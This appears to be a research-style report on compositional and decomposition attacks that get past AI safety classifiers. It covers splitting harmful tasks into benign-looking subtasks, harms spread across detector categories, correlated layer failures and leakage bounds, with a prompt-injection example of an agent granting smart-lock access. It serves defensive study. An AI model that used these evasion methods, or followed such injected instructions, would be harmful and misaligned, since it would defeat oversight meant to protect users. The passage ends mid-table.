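# Compositional attacks on AI defenses built from separate detectors

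## How defenses built from separate detectors work

Companies that offer large language models to the public, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, train those models to refuse harmful requests and also run detectors alongside them. A detector is a classifier that reads part of an AI service's traffic and scores it for harm. Some detectors, called guard models, are themselves language models, often small ones that a developer has retrained for the purpose. Others are far simpler, such as a probe, which is a small formula that computes a single score from the numbers inside the main model as it processes a text.

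A detector's position in the system determines what it can catch. A detector that reads the prompt can stop a request before the main model starts to answer. One that reads the answer can stop harmful text that a harmless-looking prompt produced, and some detectors read the answer together with its prompt. When the model works as an agent, running commands, browsing the web or sending email for a user, a detector can also read those actions and their results. A company that worries about several kinds of harm may train a detector for each, and then it needs a way to combine their outputs. The simplest way is the union rule, which blocks a request if any detector flags it.

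A compositional attack exploits the separation between detectors by using parts that each pass the detector that checks them but are harmful when combined. As a harmless example, suppose a newspaper's puzzle assistant may help with clues but must not give out the solution to the weekly prize crossword. It refuses a reader who asks for the finished grid, but a reader who asks about each of the thirty clues separately gets thirty ordinary hints and copies them into the grid. Splitting a forbidden task into acceptable-looking subtasks and combining the answers is called a decomposition attack. It is hard to stop because every step matches a benign request, such as the identical message from an honest reader stuck on 4 down.

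The crossword reader could cross other boundaries too. If the newspaper runs one detector for contest cheating and another for copying of its paid content, a request can fall between the two categories and trigger neither. The reader could send a photograph of the grid and type only "what goes in the row I circled?", so that neither the picture nor the text reveals much alone. The answer "heron" looks harmless unless it is read with the clue. The reader can also spread the thirty questions over thirty turns of one conversation, or five friends can ask six each from their own accounts and pool the answers where the newspaper can't see them.

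### Scores and error rates

A detector outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and the service acts when the score passes a threshold its operators chose. A lower threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent users. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags.

Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The detector flags 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of blocked requests are harmless. Under the union rule, five detectors that each flag 1 percent of harmless traffic, and that err independently, together flag almost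 5 percent of it. A company that keeps adding detectors therefore has to set each one to flag fewer requests if it wants to keep its customers.

Attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal despite the defense. It differs from recall because it counts whole attempts, and an attacker can try again. Against a detector with 95 percent recall, an attacker who makes twenty independent tries has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. So high recall on a list of harmful prompts does not by itself imply a low attack success rate.

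### RouteGuard, a design with five experts

A company could use a single guard model instead of several detectors. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard each cover a whole list of harms with one network. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that such a model suffers from "task interference", because different harms call for different decision boundaries and fitting them all into one set of parameters blurs them. Their example is an agent that deletes a user's emails without permission. A rule about agents has to classify this as unsafe, but the usual definitions of harmful content and cyber misuse may both allow it, since the emails may contain nothing offensive and nobody has hacked anything.

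They also argue that separate detectors are easier to maintain. When a new kind of harm appears, the owner can train one more detector and leave the rest alone. The owner of a single model can retrain it on everything, which is expensive and means checking all the old boundaries again. Training it further on only the new harm tends to make it worse at detecting the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

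Mo and colleagues assembled GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine earlier datasets, and relabeled them using a single list of 15 harm categories. Three language models from different companies assigned the same labels to 20,133 of the conversations, and human annotators resolved the disagreements on the other 12,327. About a third of the unsafe conversations have more than one label.

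The paper's defense, RouteGuard, divides the categories into five domains and trains a small expert detector for each. The agent expert covers only agent safety. The cyber expert covers cyberattacks, copyright violations, and the sensitive information of organizations and governments. The harm expert covers physical harm, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, and abuse of animals and children. The social expert covers hate speech, contested politics, misinformation and sexual content, and the fifth expert covers non-violent unethical behavior. Together they cover 14 of the 15 categories. The paper's list assigns terrorism and organized crime, the remaining category, to no expert. This is presumably an error in the write-up, but dividing categories among detectors can also leave gaps like this.

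A conversation x then passes through the system as follows.

1. A router, itself a guard model, reads x and writes out the set of domains that seem relevant, R(x). For a conversation that touches on both agents and hacking it might write {agent, cyber}. For one that looks safe it writes the empty set, {}. Mo and colleagues call this the null route, and no expert runs.
2. Each expert Eᵢ that the router has selected reads the whole conversation and lists the violations it finds within its own domain Dᵢ, or returns "none".
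3. The system takes the union of those lists, V(x) = ∪ Eᵢ(x), over all i in R(x). If V(x) is empty, the conversation counts as safe. Otherwise it is unsafe, and V(x) names the kinds of harm.

The agent that deletes emails should get the route {agent}, and the agent expert should return "agent safety". That one label is enough to make the verdict unsafe. A question about soup should get the route {} and take almost no compute to check.

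The training targets follow from the same division. If V* is the true set of violations in a conversation, the correct output for expert i is V* ∩ Dᵢ, the violations in its own domain. When a conversation contains only harms from other domains, the correct output is "none", the same as for a harmless conversation. An expert's "none" therefore means only that it detected no violations in its own domain.

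The router's target is the set of domains that contain at least one true violation. Its accuracy matters a lot because a harmful conversation that gets the null route reaches no expert. When Mo and colleagues tried four conventional routing methods with the same five experts, the main category score fell from about 71 to between 49 and 59.

That score is an F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. The formula is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrong flags and FN the number of misses. A detector that finds 80 of 100 harmful cases and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones scores 160/200, or 0.80. One that finds only 10 of the 100 and never flags anything wrongly scores 20/110, or about 0.18, despite perfect precision. With many categories, macro F1 is the plain mean of the scores for each category,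 so a rare category such as child abuse counts as much as hate speech. Micro F1 is calculated from the pooled counts, so common categories dominate it.

The table compares RouteGuard, using its largest router, with the best result any single fine-tuned model achieved on each measure. The "familiar" columns use test conversations from the same sources as the training data. The "held-out" columns use two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training.

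| Measure (percent) | Familiar: best single model | Familiar: RouteGuard | Held-out: best single model | Held-out: RouteGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe accuracy | 89.17 | 89.19 | 84.77 | 87.09 |
| F1 for "unsafe" | 91.38 | 91.48 | 66.11 | 66.33 |
| Macro F1 over categories | 70.54 | 70.99 | 28.93 | 30.37 |
| Micro F1 over categories | 71.84 | 72.21 | 46.38 | 53.00 |

On familiar data the gain is under half a point, which another random seed might erase. The clear improvement is in naming the harm, where the scores are 53 against 46 (bottom right corner). The F1 scores for detecting whether a held-out conversation is unsafe are nearly equal. The improvement would therefore matter little to a service that blocks everything its detectors flag, but more to one that treats self-harm differently from hacking. The category scores count only conversations that really are unsafe, so false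 alarms on harmless ones don't lower them. Half of GuardZoo is unsafe, unlike the traffic of any real service.

The bigger number, to my eye at least as a matter of engineering, is the drop from left to right.

Macro F1 falls from about 71 to about 30 on conversations from unfamiliar sources, both for the single models and for RouteGuard.

Specialization helps some domains much more than others. At the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, the agent expert scored 94.4 in its own domain, compared with 80.6 for a single model of the same size and 83.1 for one more than ten times larger. The cyber expert scored three points higher than the single model of the same size, while the expert for non-violent misconduct scored one point lower. On social harms, the large single model outscored the small expert, 74.2 to 70.7. To test whether the advantage came merely from having five detectors, Mo and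 colleagues also trained five generalists that each covered every category. The generalists scored slightly higher on macro F1 with a small router, but the specialists did better with a larger one.

To test the argument about upkeep, Mo and colleagues introduced the five domains one after another. The single models became less accurate at naming harms with each new domain. RouteGuard kept its accuracy better, with its old experts frozen and only the router and the newest expert in training. The router also trained on a 20 percent sample of data from all the domains, and Mo and colleagues concede that their result depends on having such a sample. Adding a harm to this design therefore takes little training, but developers still have to train the router to recognize it.

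### The classifiers around Claude Fable

Anthropic has described a set of detectors in live use. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to vetted organizations. Fable has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. The Fable 5 system card, the technical report released with the model, adds another area, the development of frontier language models. Anthropic at first guarded this area differently but later treated it like the others.

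When one of these classifiers fired at launch, the service answered with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing, and told the user about the switch. More than 95 percent of sessions in the early data had no such fallback.

Anthropic can remove separate classifiers one at a time, a practical advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. Cyber defenders got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic planned to offer biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Anthropic can also add a classifier quickly. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases.

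After the return, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop, in four classes.

| Class of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block for the general public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
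| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, teaching | Allow, apart from false positives |

In the high-risk class, legitimate and malicious requests are hard to tell apart. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, sends much the same requests as a criminal attacker. According to Anthropic, the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a classifier cannot reliably determine either from the text of a request. Anthropic blocks both until it has better ways to check who its users are.

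The treatment of the low-risk class comes from what Anthropic calls the "safety margin". Anthropic sets the classifier's boundary well inside the range of harmless requests, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This deliberately accepts more false positives in return for fewer misses, which is the threshold tradeoff described earlier. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models.

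Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage defense against cyber misuse. A probe monitors the model's internal activations on all traffic and escalates any conversation that appears related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the escalated conversations, and its output is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block. The probe works roughly like RouteGuard's router, and the second model does not check conversations that the probe does not escalate for cyber misuse. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, variations that mimic the jailbreaks it is most concerned about, and attacks generated by automated testers, with extra weight on long agentic tasks.

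A classifier's margin can cover most of a field. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged the possible harm catastrophic and did not want to hold back the whole model while it refined one classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic narrowed the block in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate permitted from safeguarded content, to add detailed exemptions for benign uses. They then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85 percent. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which was Claude Opus 5 at the time of the update.

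Outside tests give some idea of how much diverting tasks to a weaker model lowers performance. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined pass rate of 22.0 percent implies that the safeguards diverted around 15 percent of the tasks, three times the maximum share that Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions at launch.

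Anthropic's Fable 5.1 classifiers flagged essentially every harmful example in the company's cyber test set. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. These tests measure recall only on requests that are harmful on their own, and a compositional attack is designed to contain none. A more relevant internal test gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and let it rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier Claude models, though Anthropic notes that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber use.

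The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing as before, one model in two configurations, with "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" on Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports that Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent on a benchmark of scientific work by agents, and attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. So the classifiers still block some legitimate science, though they block little of it on that benchmark.

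Each classifier has a limited scope, however wide its margin. According to Anthropic's list for Fable 5, the cyber classifier does not cover fraud or scams without malware, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, solving captchas (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots), web scraping or cheating in games. Anthropic does not consider all of these harmful, and it leaves some of the harmful ones to "separate classifiers".

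## Why detectors that each judge a part can miss the whole

Training one more classifier does not stop a compositional attack, which can get through even when every detector classifies its own part correctly.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the condition for a decomposition attack formally. A user with a harmful aim h sends requests q₁, …, qₖ such that:

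- ⋃ qᵢ ⊨ h: the requests together are enough to achieve h.
- qᵢ ⊭ h for every i: no request is enough by itself.

The cheating crossword reader's thirty questions meet this condition, since together the hints fill the grid but each fills only one entry. The condition concerns only what the requests achieve, and a request that achieves little can still reveal the attacker's aim, as when the reader mentions the prize. A successful attack therefore also needs every request to look acceptable to the detector that reads it. The condition can also hold when the attacker doesn't need all the requests. Twenty-five answers may be enough to guess the last five, so a service that waits for the thirtieth question may act too late.

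### A property that only the pair has

Suppose the newspaper cuts each of two prize pictures into a left half and a right half, and lets a reader ask for one left half and one right half. It wants to prevent readers from getting both halves of the same picture, because only a matching pair gives away the solution. One detector reads the request for the left half, and another reads the request for the right half.

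| | Right half of picture 1 | Right half of picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of picture 1 | Solution | Harmless |
| Left half of picture 2 | Harmless | Solution |

The detectors have to pass all four halves to let both harmless pairs through. But the two solutions consist of the same four halves, so they get through too. To stop both solutions, the newspaper has to block at least one of the harmless pairs. Better training doesn't help, because every half belongs to one solution and one harmless pair. A holistic monitor, which judges all the relevant material together, only has to check whether the picture numbers match.

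Two papers prove that AI agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) considers capabilities that combine by a logical AND, so that anyone who has both a and b gains a third, forbidden capability. An agent with only a is safe, and so is an agent with only b, but together they have the forbidden capability. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), one agent never requests any program, and the other requests a dangerous one only when it runs alongside the first, so testing each agent alone would find nothing wrong. The same paper shows that the whole system can be checked in principle, because if each agent's context can take at most N values, a system of n agents either calls a dangerous program within Nⁿ steps or never does. With a thousand values and only three agents, that is a billion steps.

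These proofs show that separate detectors cannot guarantee catching an attack, but not how often they catch one in practice. That depends on how much evidence the parts carry, and real requests usually carry some, unlike the half pictures.

### How often the union rule catches an attack

If a detector flags part i of an attack with probability pᵢ, and the flags on different parts are independent, then the union rule catches the attack with probability

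1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The product is the chance that every part passes.

Realistic values for pᵢ come from DecompBench, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks designed to split into harmless-looking subtasks. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave each subtask separately to three guard models. Llama Guard 4 labeled 97.3 percent of the subtasks benign, Qwen3Guard 96.5 percent and IBM's Granite Guardian 97.0 percent. A task has six subtasks on average, so with pᵢ at 3 percent, the formula gives the chance of at least one flag as 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17 percent. That chance is 9 percent for the shortest tasks, which have three subtasks, and 24 percent for the longest, which have nine.

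The independence assumption favors the defense here. Without it, the probability of catching an attack can lie anywhere between the largest pᵢ and the sum of them all. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives this range for false alarms, and it applies equally to catches. Here the range is 3 to 18 percent, so the 17 percent estimate that assumes independence is close to the top. If the suspicious-looking subtasks cluster in a few clumsy attacks, the guard models catch fewer attacks than the formula predicts.

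More accurate guard models would probably not help much, because the existing ones already label most subtasks correctly. Human checkers read 150 randomly chosen subtasks and agreed with the guard models' labels on 95 to 99 percent of them.

Honest users also send requests that match individual steps of an attack, which this report calls matched benign requests. Kothamasu and colleagues did not measure how often guard models flag these, but if an attack's subtask looks just like ordinary office work, a guard model will flag both at about the same rate. An office worker who sends six matched benign requests then also has about a 17 percent chance of being flagged, so the operator learns almost nothing from a flag about who is attacking.

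*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives an upper bound on how often separate detectors can catch an attack split into parts, when flagging any part counts as catching the attack. Let αᵢ be the false-positive rate on part i, and let TVᵢ be the total variation distance between the attack and harmless versions of that part, which is the largest difference in flagging rates that any rule could produce between them. A detector flags part i of an attack with probability at most αᵢ + TVᵢ, so the probability of catching the attack is at most Σαᵢ + ΣTVᵢ. With six parts, each with a 3 percent false-positive rate and a distance of 1 percent, the bound is 24 percent, and 18 of those points come from flags that honest users would also get. Checking more parts therefore raises detection mainly by raising false alarms. The bound does not apply to monitors that score the parts jointly.

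### What combined evidence adds and what rarity takes away

A monitor that scores the parts jointly can add up clues too weak to justify a flag on their own. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic:

odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

The likelihood ratio rᵢ is how many times more often attackers show clue i than honest users do. Together, six clues that each double the odds multiply them by 64.

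The union rule, which flags any user who shows a sign even once, wastes most of the evidence in faint signs. Suppose that 60 percent of attackers' requests and 30 percent of honest users' requests show some faint sign. Over six requests, the union rule flags 99.6 percent of attackers and 88 percent of honest users. A monitor that counts the signs and flags users who show at least five catches 23 percent of attackers but flags only 1.1 percent of honest users. The operator could also reduce the union rule's false positive rate to 1.1 percent by acting on a small random share of the signs, but the rule would then catch about 2 percent of attackers.

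Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the clues are independent both among attackers and among honest users. Two clues with the same cause, such as two unusual phrases that both come from a user's profession, provide little more evidence than one.

Even independent clues may not be enough to identify an attacker when attackers are rare. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, the odds that a given user is one start at 1 to 9,999. Six clues that each double the odds raise them to 64 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.6 percent, so more than 99 in 100 of the users who show all six clues are honest. A user would have to show fourteen such clues to be more likely than not an attacker.

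In computer security, this argument comes from *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are.

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises one per 1,000, only about 2 percent are real. Lowering the detection rate matters much less. A detector that catches only 70 percent of intrusions, with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, still has 58 percent real alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and factories, he also expected staff to ignore a system long before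 most of its alarms were false.

Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-positive rate instead of F1, because F1 depends on how common misuse is, and misuse is far more common in a benchmark than in real use. Their limit, a false-positive rate below 10 percent, is very loose for a public service. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, a monitor at that limit could flag about a thousand honest users for every attacker.

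How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. Blocking a conversation over a 0.6 percent probability would be absurd, but sending it to a slower, more accurate monitor, as Anthropic does in its two-stage cyber defense, may be reasonable. If the second monitor supplies new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability rises to 39 percent, but it hardly changes if that monitor only uses the same evidence as the first.

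### Sharing a false-positive budget

An operator can hold the total false-positive rate at α with k detectors under the union rule by allowing each detector a rate of α/k. This is the Bonferroni correction, and it works however the false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the Šidák correction allows each detector slightly more, 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). For five detectors and a total of 1 percent, Bonferroni allows each detector 0.200 percent and Šidák allows 0.201 percent.

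The loss in recall depends on how well a detector separates harmful from harmless traffic. Suppose a detector's scores follow a bell curve for each kind of traffic, with the averages three standard deviations apart. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, its recall is 75 percent. If it shares that 1 percent with four other detectors, its recall falls to 55 percent. If the 1 percent must cover a whole conversation of six messages, the five detectors have thirty chances to raise a false alarm, and recall on a single harmful message falls to about 34 percent.

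Extra detectors can add little. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes a system that monitors classifiers for signs that their traffic has changed. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier did not increase the total. These figures do not account for the extra false alarms from the larger sets.

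An alternative is to set one threshold on a combined score, as *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) does in measuring fraud detection for AI agents that spend money. Its designers argue that the limit on flagged cases should apply to the final decision. They calculate that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10 percent of cases, would together send 47 percent to review. A combined score also lets weak signals from several detectors add up, but it can't add information that none of the detectors received. If they process only the current message, combining their scores reveals nothing more about the previous five.

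### Measuring what the answers leak

The calculations above treat each request as evidence about the user's intentions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, look at how much the answers help the attacker. They distinguish "security adversaries", who try to force a model to produce a forbidden output, from "inferential adversaries", who try to learn a forbidden fact, even if every output is permissible. A perfect output filter would defeat a security adversary but might do nothing to stop an inferential one.

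Take a forbidden question q with correct answer a\*, and let h be the record of the attacker's exchanges with the model. Write p(a\*|q) for the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before the exchanges and p(a\*|h, q) for the confidence afterward. Glukhov and colleagues define the impermissible information leakage as

IIL = p(a\*|h, q) × log [ p(a\*|h, q) / p(a\*|q) ].

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and the factor in front weights that by the attacker's final confidence. An attacker who goes from 10 percent confidence to 90 percent is nine times more confident, and the leakage is about 1.98 (with natural logarithms). One who goes from 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent is also nine times more confident, but the leakage is only 0.02 because that attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. If the attacker already knew the answer, the leakage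 is zero, so the service is responsible only for the confidence it added.

Glukhov and colleagues compared a decomposition attack with a conventional jailbreak on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, with a guard model filtering inputs and outputs. The decomposition attack leaked roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as much as the jailbreak and set off fewer flags. One of the four differences in leakage was small enough to be due to chance.

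To guarantee a limit on total leakage, a service would have to cap the expected leakage of each answer at ε, even for the worst question and the best-placed attacker. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers then leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between answers. That term is zero when the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. In that case, a service that wants to keep the total within B can let each answer leak at most B/k.

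The theorem covers stateless defenses, which judge each request alone, because an attacker can open a new conversation for every question. A stateful monitor, which keeps evidence from earlier requests, could better limit the total information released across requests. However, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) shows a limit to this improvement when the service cannot know who combines the answers.

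They also construct a defense that meets the guarantee. It returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty string otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that one answer could leak, capped at 1. Suppose one crossword hint can leak at most 0.6, and the newspaper wants six hints together to leak at most 0.6. Then ε is 0.1 and t is one-sixth. An honest solver stuck on 4 down gets a hint one time in six, so the assistant loses five-sixths of its value to that solver.

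A better defense might waste less, so Glukhov and colleagues also derive a limit for every defense that caps leakage at ε. An honest user can expect to learn at most ε plus two other amounts from an answer. The first grows as the user's question and prior knowledge become less like an attacker's. The second is what the answer teaches about permissible matters. The limit leaves plenty of room for someone asking about soup. But if the user's question and background match the attacker's, the first amount is close to zero, and the cap on leakage also limits useful answers.

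The trade-off applies to worst-case guarantees, but a company may be content to catch most attackers. The quantities are also hard to obtain, because a service would need to know which questions are forbidden, what every plausible attacker already believes, and which set of k questions would reveal the most. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that checking all the combinations becomes increasingly difficult. Their framework is more useful for measuring what an attack gained than for deciding what to block.

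### Whether layers fail independently

Companies could reply that none of them relies on one detector, and that an attack has to get past a prompt filter, an output filter, a probe and a monitor for agents. This is defense in depth, a standard engineering principle. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), five safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred, independently of one another, all fail together once in ten billion times. On DecompBench, three guard models that flagged subtasks independently would raise the chance of at least one flag in a six-part attack from about 17 percent to 43 percent.

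Programs built separately can still fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that they will not share bugs. The programs failed together far more often than independence predicted, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that found a similar problem with language models. A majority vote among programs from five models achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independence would have given.

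An intelligent opponent makes the problem worse. In the 2010s researchers proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them but a person notices little change. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defenses combine into a strong one. Against an attacker who knew the defenses, a combination designed to work well together was not much stronger than its best component. Fooling three detectors from unrelated projects at once also took only slightly larger changes to an image than fooling the strongest of them. Red-teamers have since found that layered safeguards around language models can also seem secure on a fixed test set and then fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

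Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that should replace simple multiplication. If two layers read the same input and miss harmful inputs at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When the correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is zero, the chance that both miss is the product of their individual miss rates. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, reports miss rates for 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 percent, a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies did not help in Yang's cleanest comparisons.

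Adding a different kind of layer did help. Yang paired one of the judges with 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of dangerous actions, and the pair missed 1.3 percent, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent. Yang cautions that this does not establish independence. The rules also missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions in an area they were not written for, and no attacker tried to get around them in the test.

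Testing safeguards separately can also underestimate how many benign prompts the full stack will refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around a small open model and sent it 100 benign prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Based on the safeguards' separate results, the expected number of refusals was 60. The stack refused 83, because some safeguards change how the model responds and these changes compound. Estimates from single safeguards also overstated the stack's protection against attacks wherever the data could show a difference.

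All these tests use inputs that are harmful in themselves, so when one layer misses an input, another might catch it. But a layer that passes a harmless-looking subtask has made no error for another layer to correct. The hand-written rules and the language-model judge work quite differently, but both should pass an ordinary database query, so an attack made of six ordinary queries gets past both. Another layer helps against such an attack only if it receives information that the existing layers lack, such as the other five queries when it judges each one.

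## Harms that fall between categories

Per-category detectors can miss a harmful request even when each one processes the entire request. Each detector scores only its own kind of harm, and the union rule flags a request only if at least one score passes the threshold. A harmful request can get through because it scores moderately in several categories but below the threshold in each, because no detector covers its kind of harm, or because a router sends it to the wrong expert.

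### Middling scores in several categories

Suppose the newspaper's two detectors, one for contest cheating and one for copying paid content, each block a request at a score of 0.7. The scores in this table are invented.

| Request | Cheating | Copying | At least one harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give me this week's full solution | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Turn this week's clues and answers into a newsletter for my friends | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
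| Make a worksheet for my class from an old puzzle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Give me a hint for 4 down | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The newsletter would both spoil the contest and give away paid content, but neither score reaches 0.7. The last column gives the chance that at least one harm is present, 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), if the two scores, a and b, are treated as independent probabilities. For the newsletter this is 1 − 0.45 × 0.40, or 0.82, so a service that applied its threshold to the combined number would block the request.

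The combined score is never lower than the higher of the two scores, so at the same threshold the combined rule blocks everything the union rule blocks and some other requests, a few of them harmless. A fair comparison would require raising the combined rule's threshold until both rules had the same false-positive rate. The assumption that the two scores are independent may also be wrong. If the words "prize crossword" raise both scores, the formula counts the same evidence twice.

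Many detectors don't provide scores to combine. RouteGuard's experts output only category names or "none", so a near miss doesn't show. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked 19 guardrails in *POLY-GUARD*, note that Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial services don't expose explicit scores either. For a detector built from a language model, an operator can use the probability of the word "unsafe" as a substitute. If these probabilities were calibrated, about six in ten requests scored 0.6 would be harmful, but Kang and colleagues see no clear evidence of calibration. Qwen3Guard does keep a coarse equivalent of a middling score, a third verdict called "controversial", which an operator can treat as either safe or unsafe.

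### How often categories overlap

In GuardZoo, 5,776 of the 16,423 unsafe conversations (35.17 percent) violate more than one of the 15 categories. Part of this figure comes from labels on which all three labeling models agreed and which no human adjudicated.

In one example, a user asks an agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains an instruction to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent follows it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material a model will read. The conversation has three labels (agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior), and each belongs to a different RouteGuard expert.

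The amount of overlap depends on how finely the list divides harms. Mo and colleagues started from 19 categories and merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Merging them removed those overlaps by definition, and there would probably be more overlap in the same conversations with a longer list.

Overlap helps the union rule when the violations are clear, because two detectors can then catch the same conversation. If each has a recall of 80 percent and they err independently, together they catch 96 percent. The union rule leaves a gap when the evidence is weak in every category. The 35 percent figure doesn't measure that gap, because it counts conversations that violate every category they are labeled with.

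Benchmark designers have good reason to avoid requests that show only weak evidence of harm, since people disagree about how to classify them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares detection systems on content moderation using only clearly harmful and clearly benign requests. An earlier benchmark from the same group, described in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), includes 330 borderline prompts but leaves them out of its main score. High scores on either benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how a system handles requests like the newsletter.

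An attacker might create such cases deliberately by spreading one harm over several categories. A limited search found no experiment that isolates this tactic. Such an experiment would need pairs of equally harmful requests, one concentrated in a single category and one spread over several, with matched benign requests for both. It would compare per-category detectors with a single detector trained on the same data, at the same false-positive rate. For now, the claim that this tactic defeats per-category detectors rests on indirect evidence. The evidence for attacks that split a task into steps is much stronger, because DecompBench tests them directly.

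### Categories that no detector covers

There is no standard list of harms. The two benchmarks from Mariaccia's group each have 11 categories, but only the newer one has separate categories for self-harm and harm to minors, and only the older one has "expert advice" and "government decision-making". Waibl and colleagues rejected other groups' lists because some were too granular, with more than 50 categories, and others were lopsided, with several categories for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offenses and harassment.

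Kang and colleagues tested guard models on rules outside the models' own lists. They collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law and social media, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then used language models to write examples that break a rule, along with harmless counterparts on the same topic. The table gives recall for five of the guardrails.

| Recall (percent) | Finance | Law | Data protection (GDPR) | Cybersecurity |
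|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0 | 74.3 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
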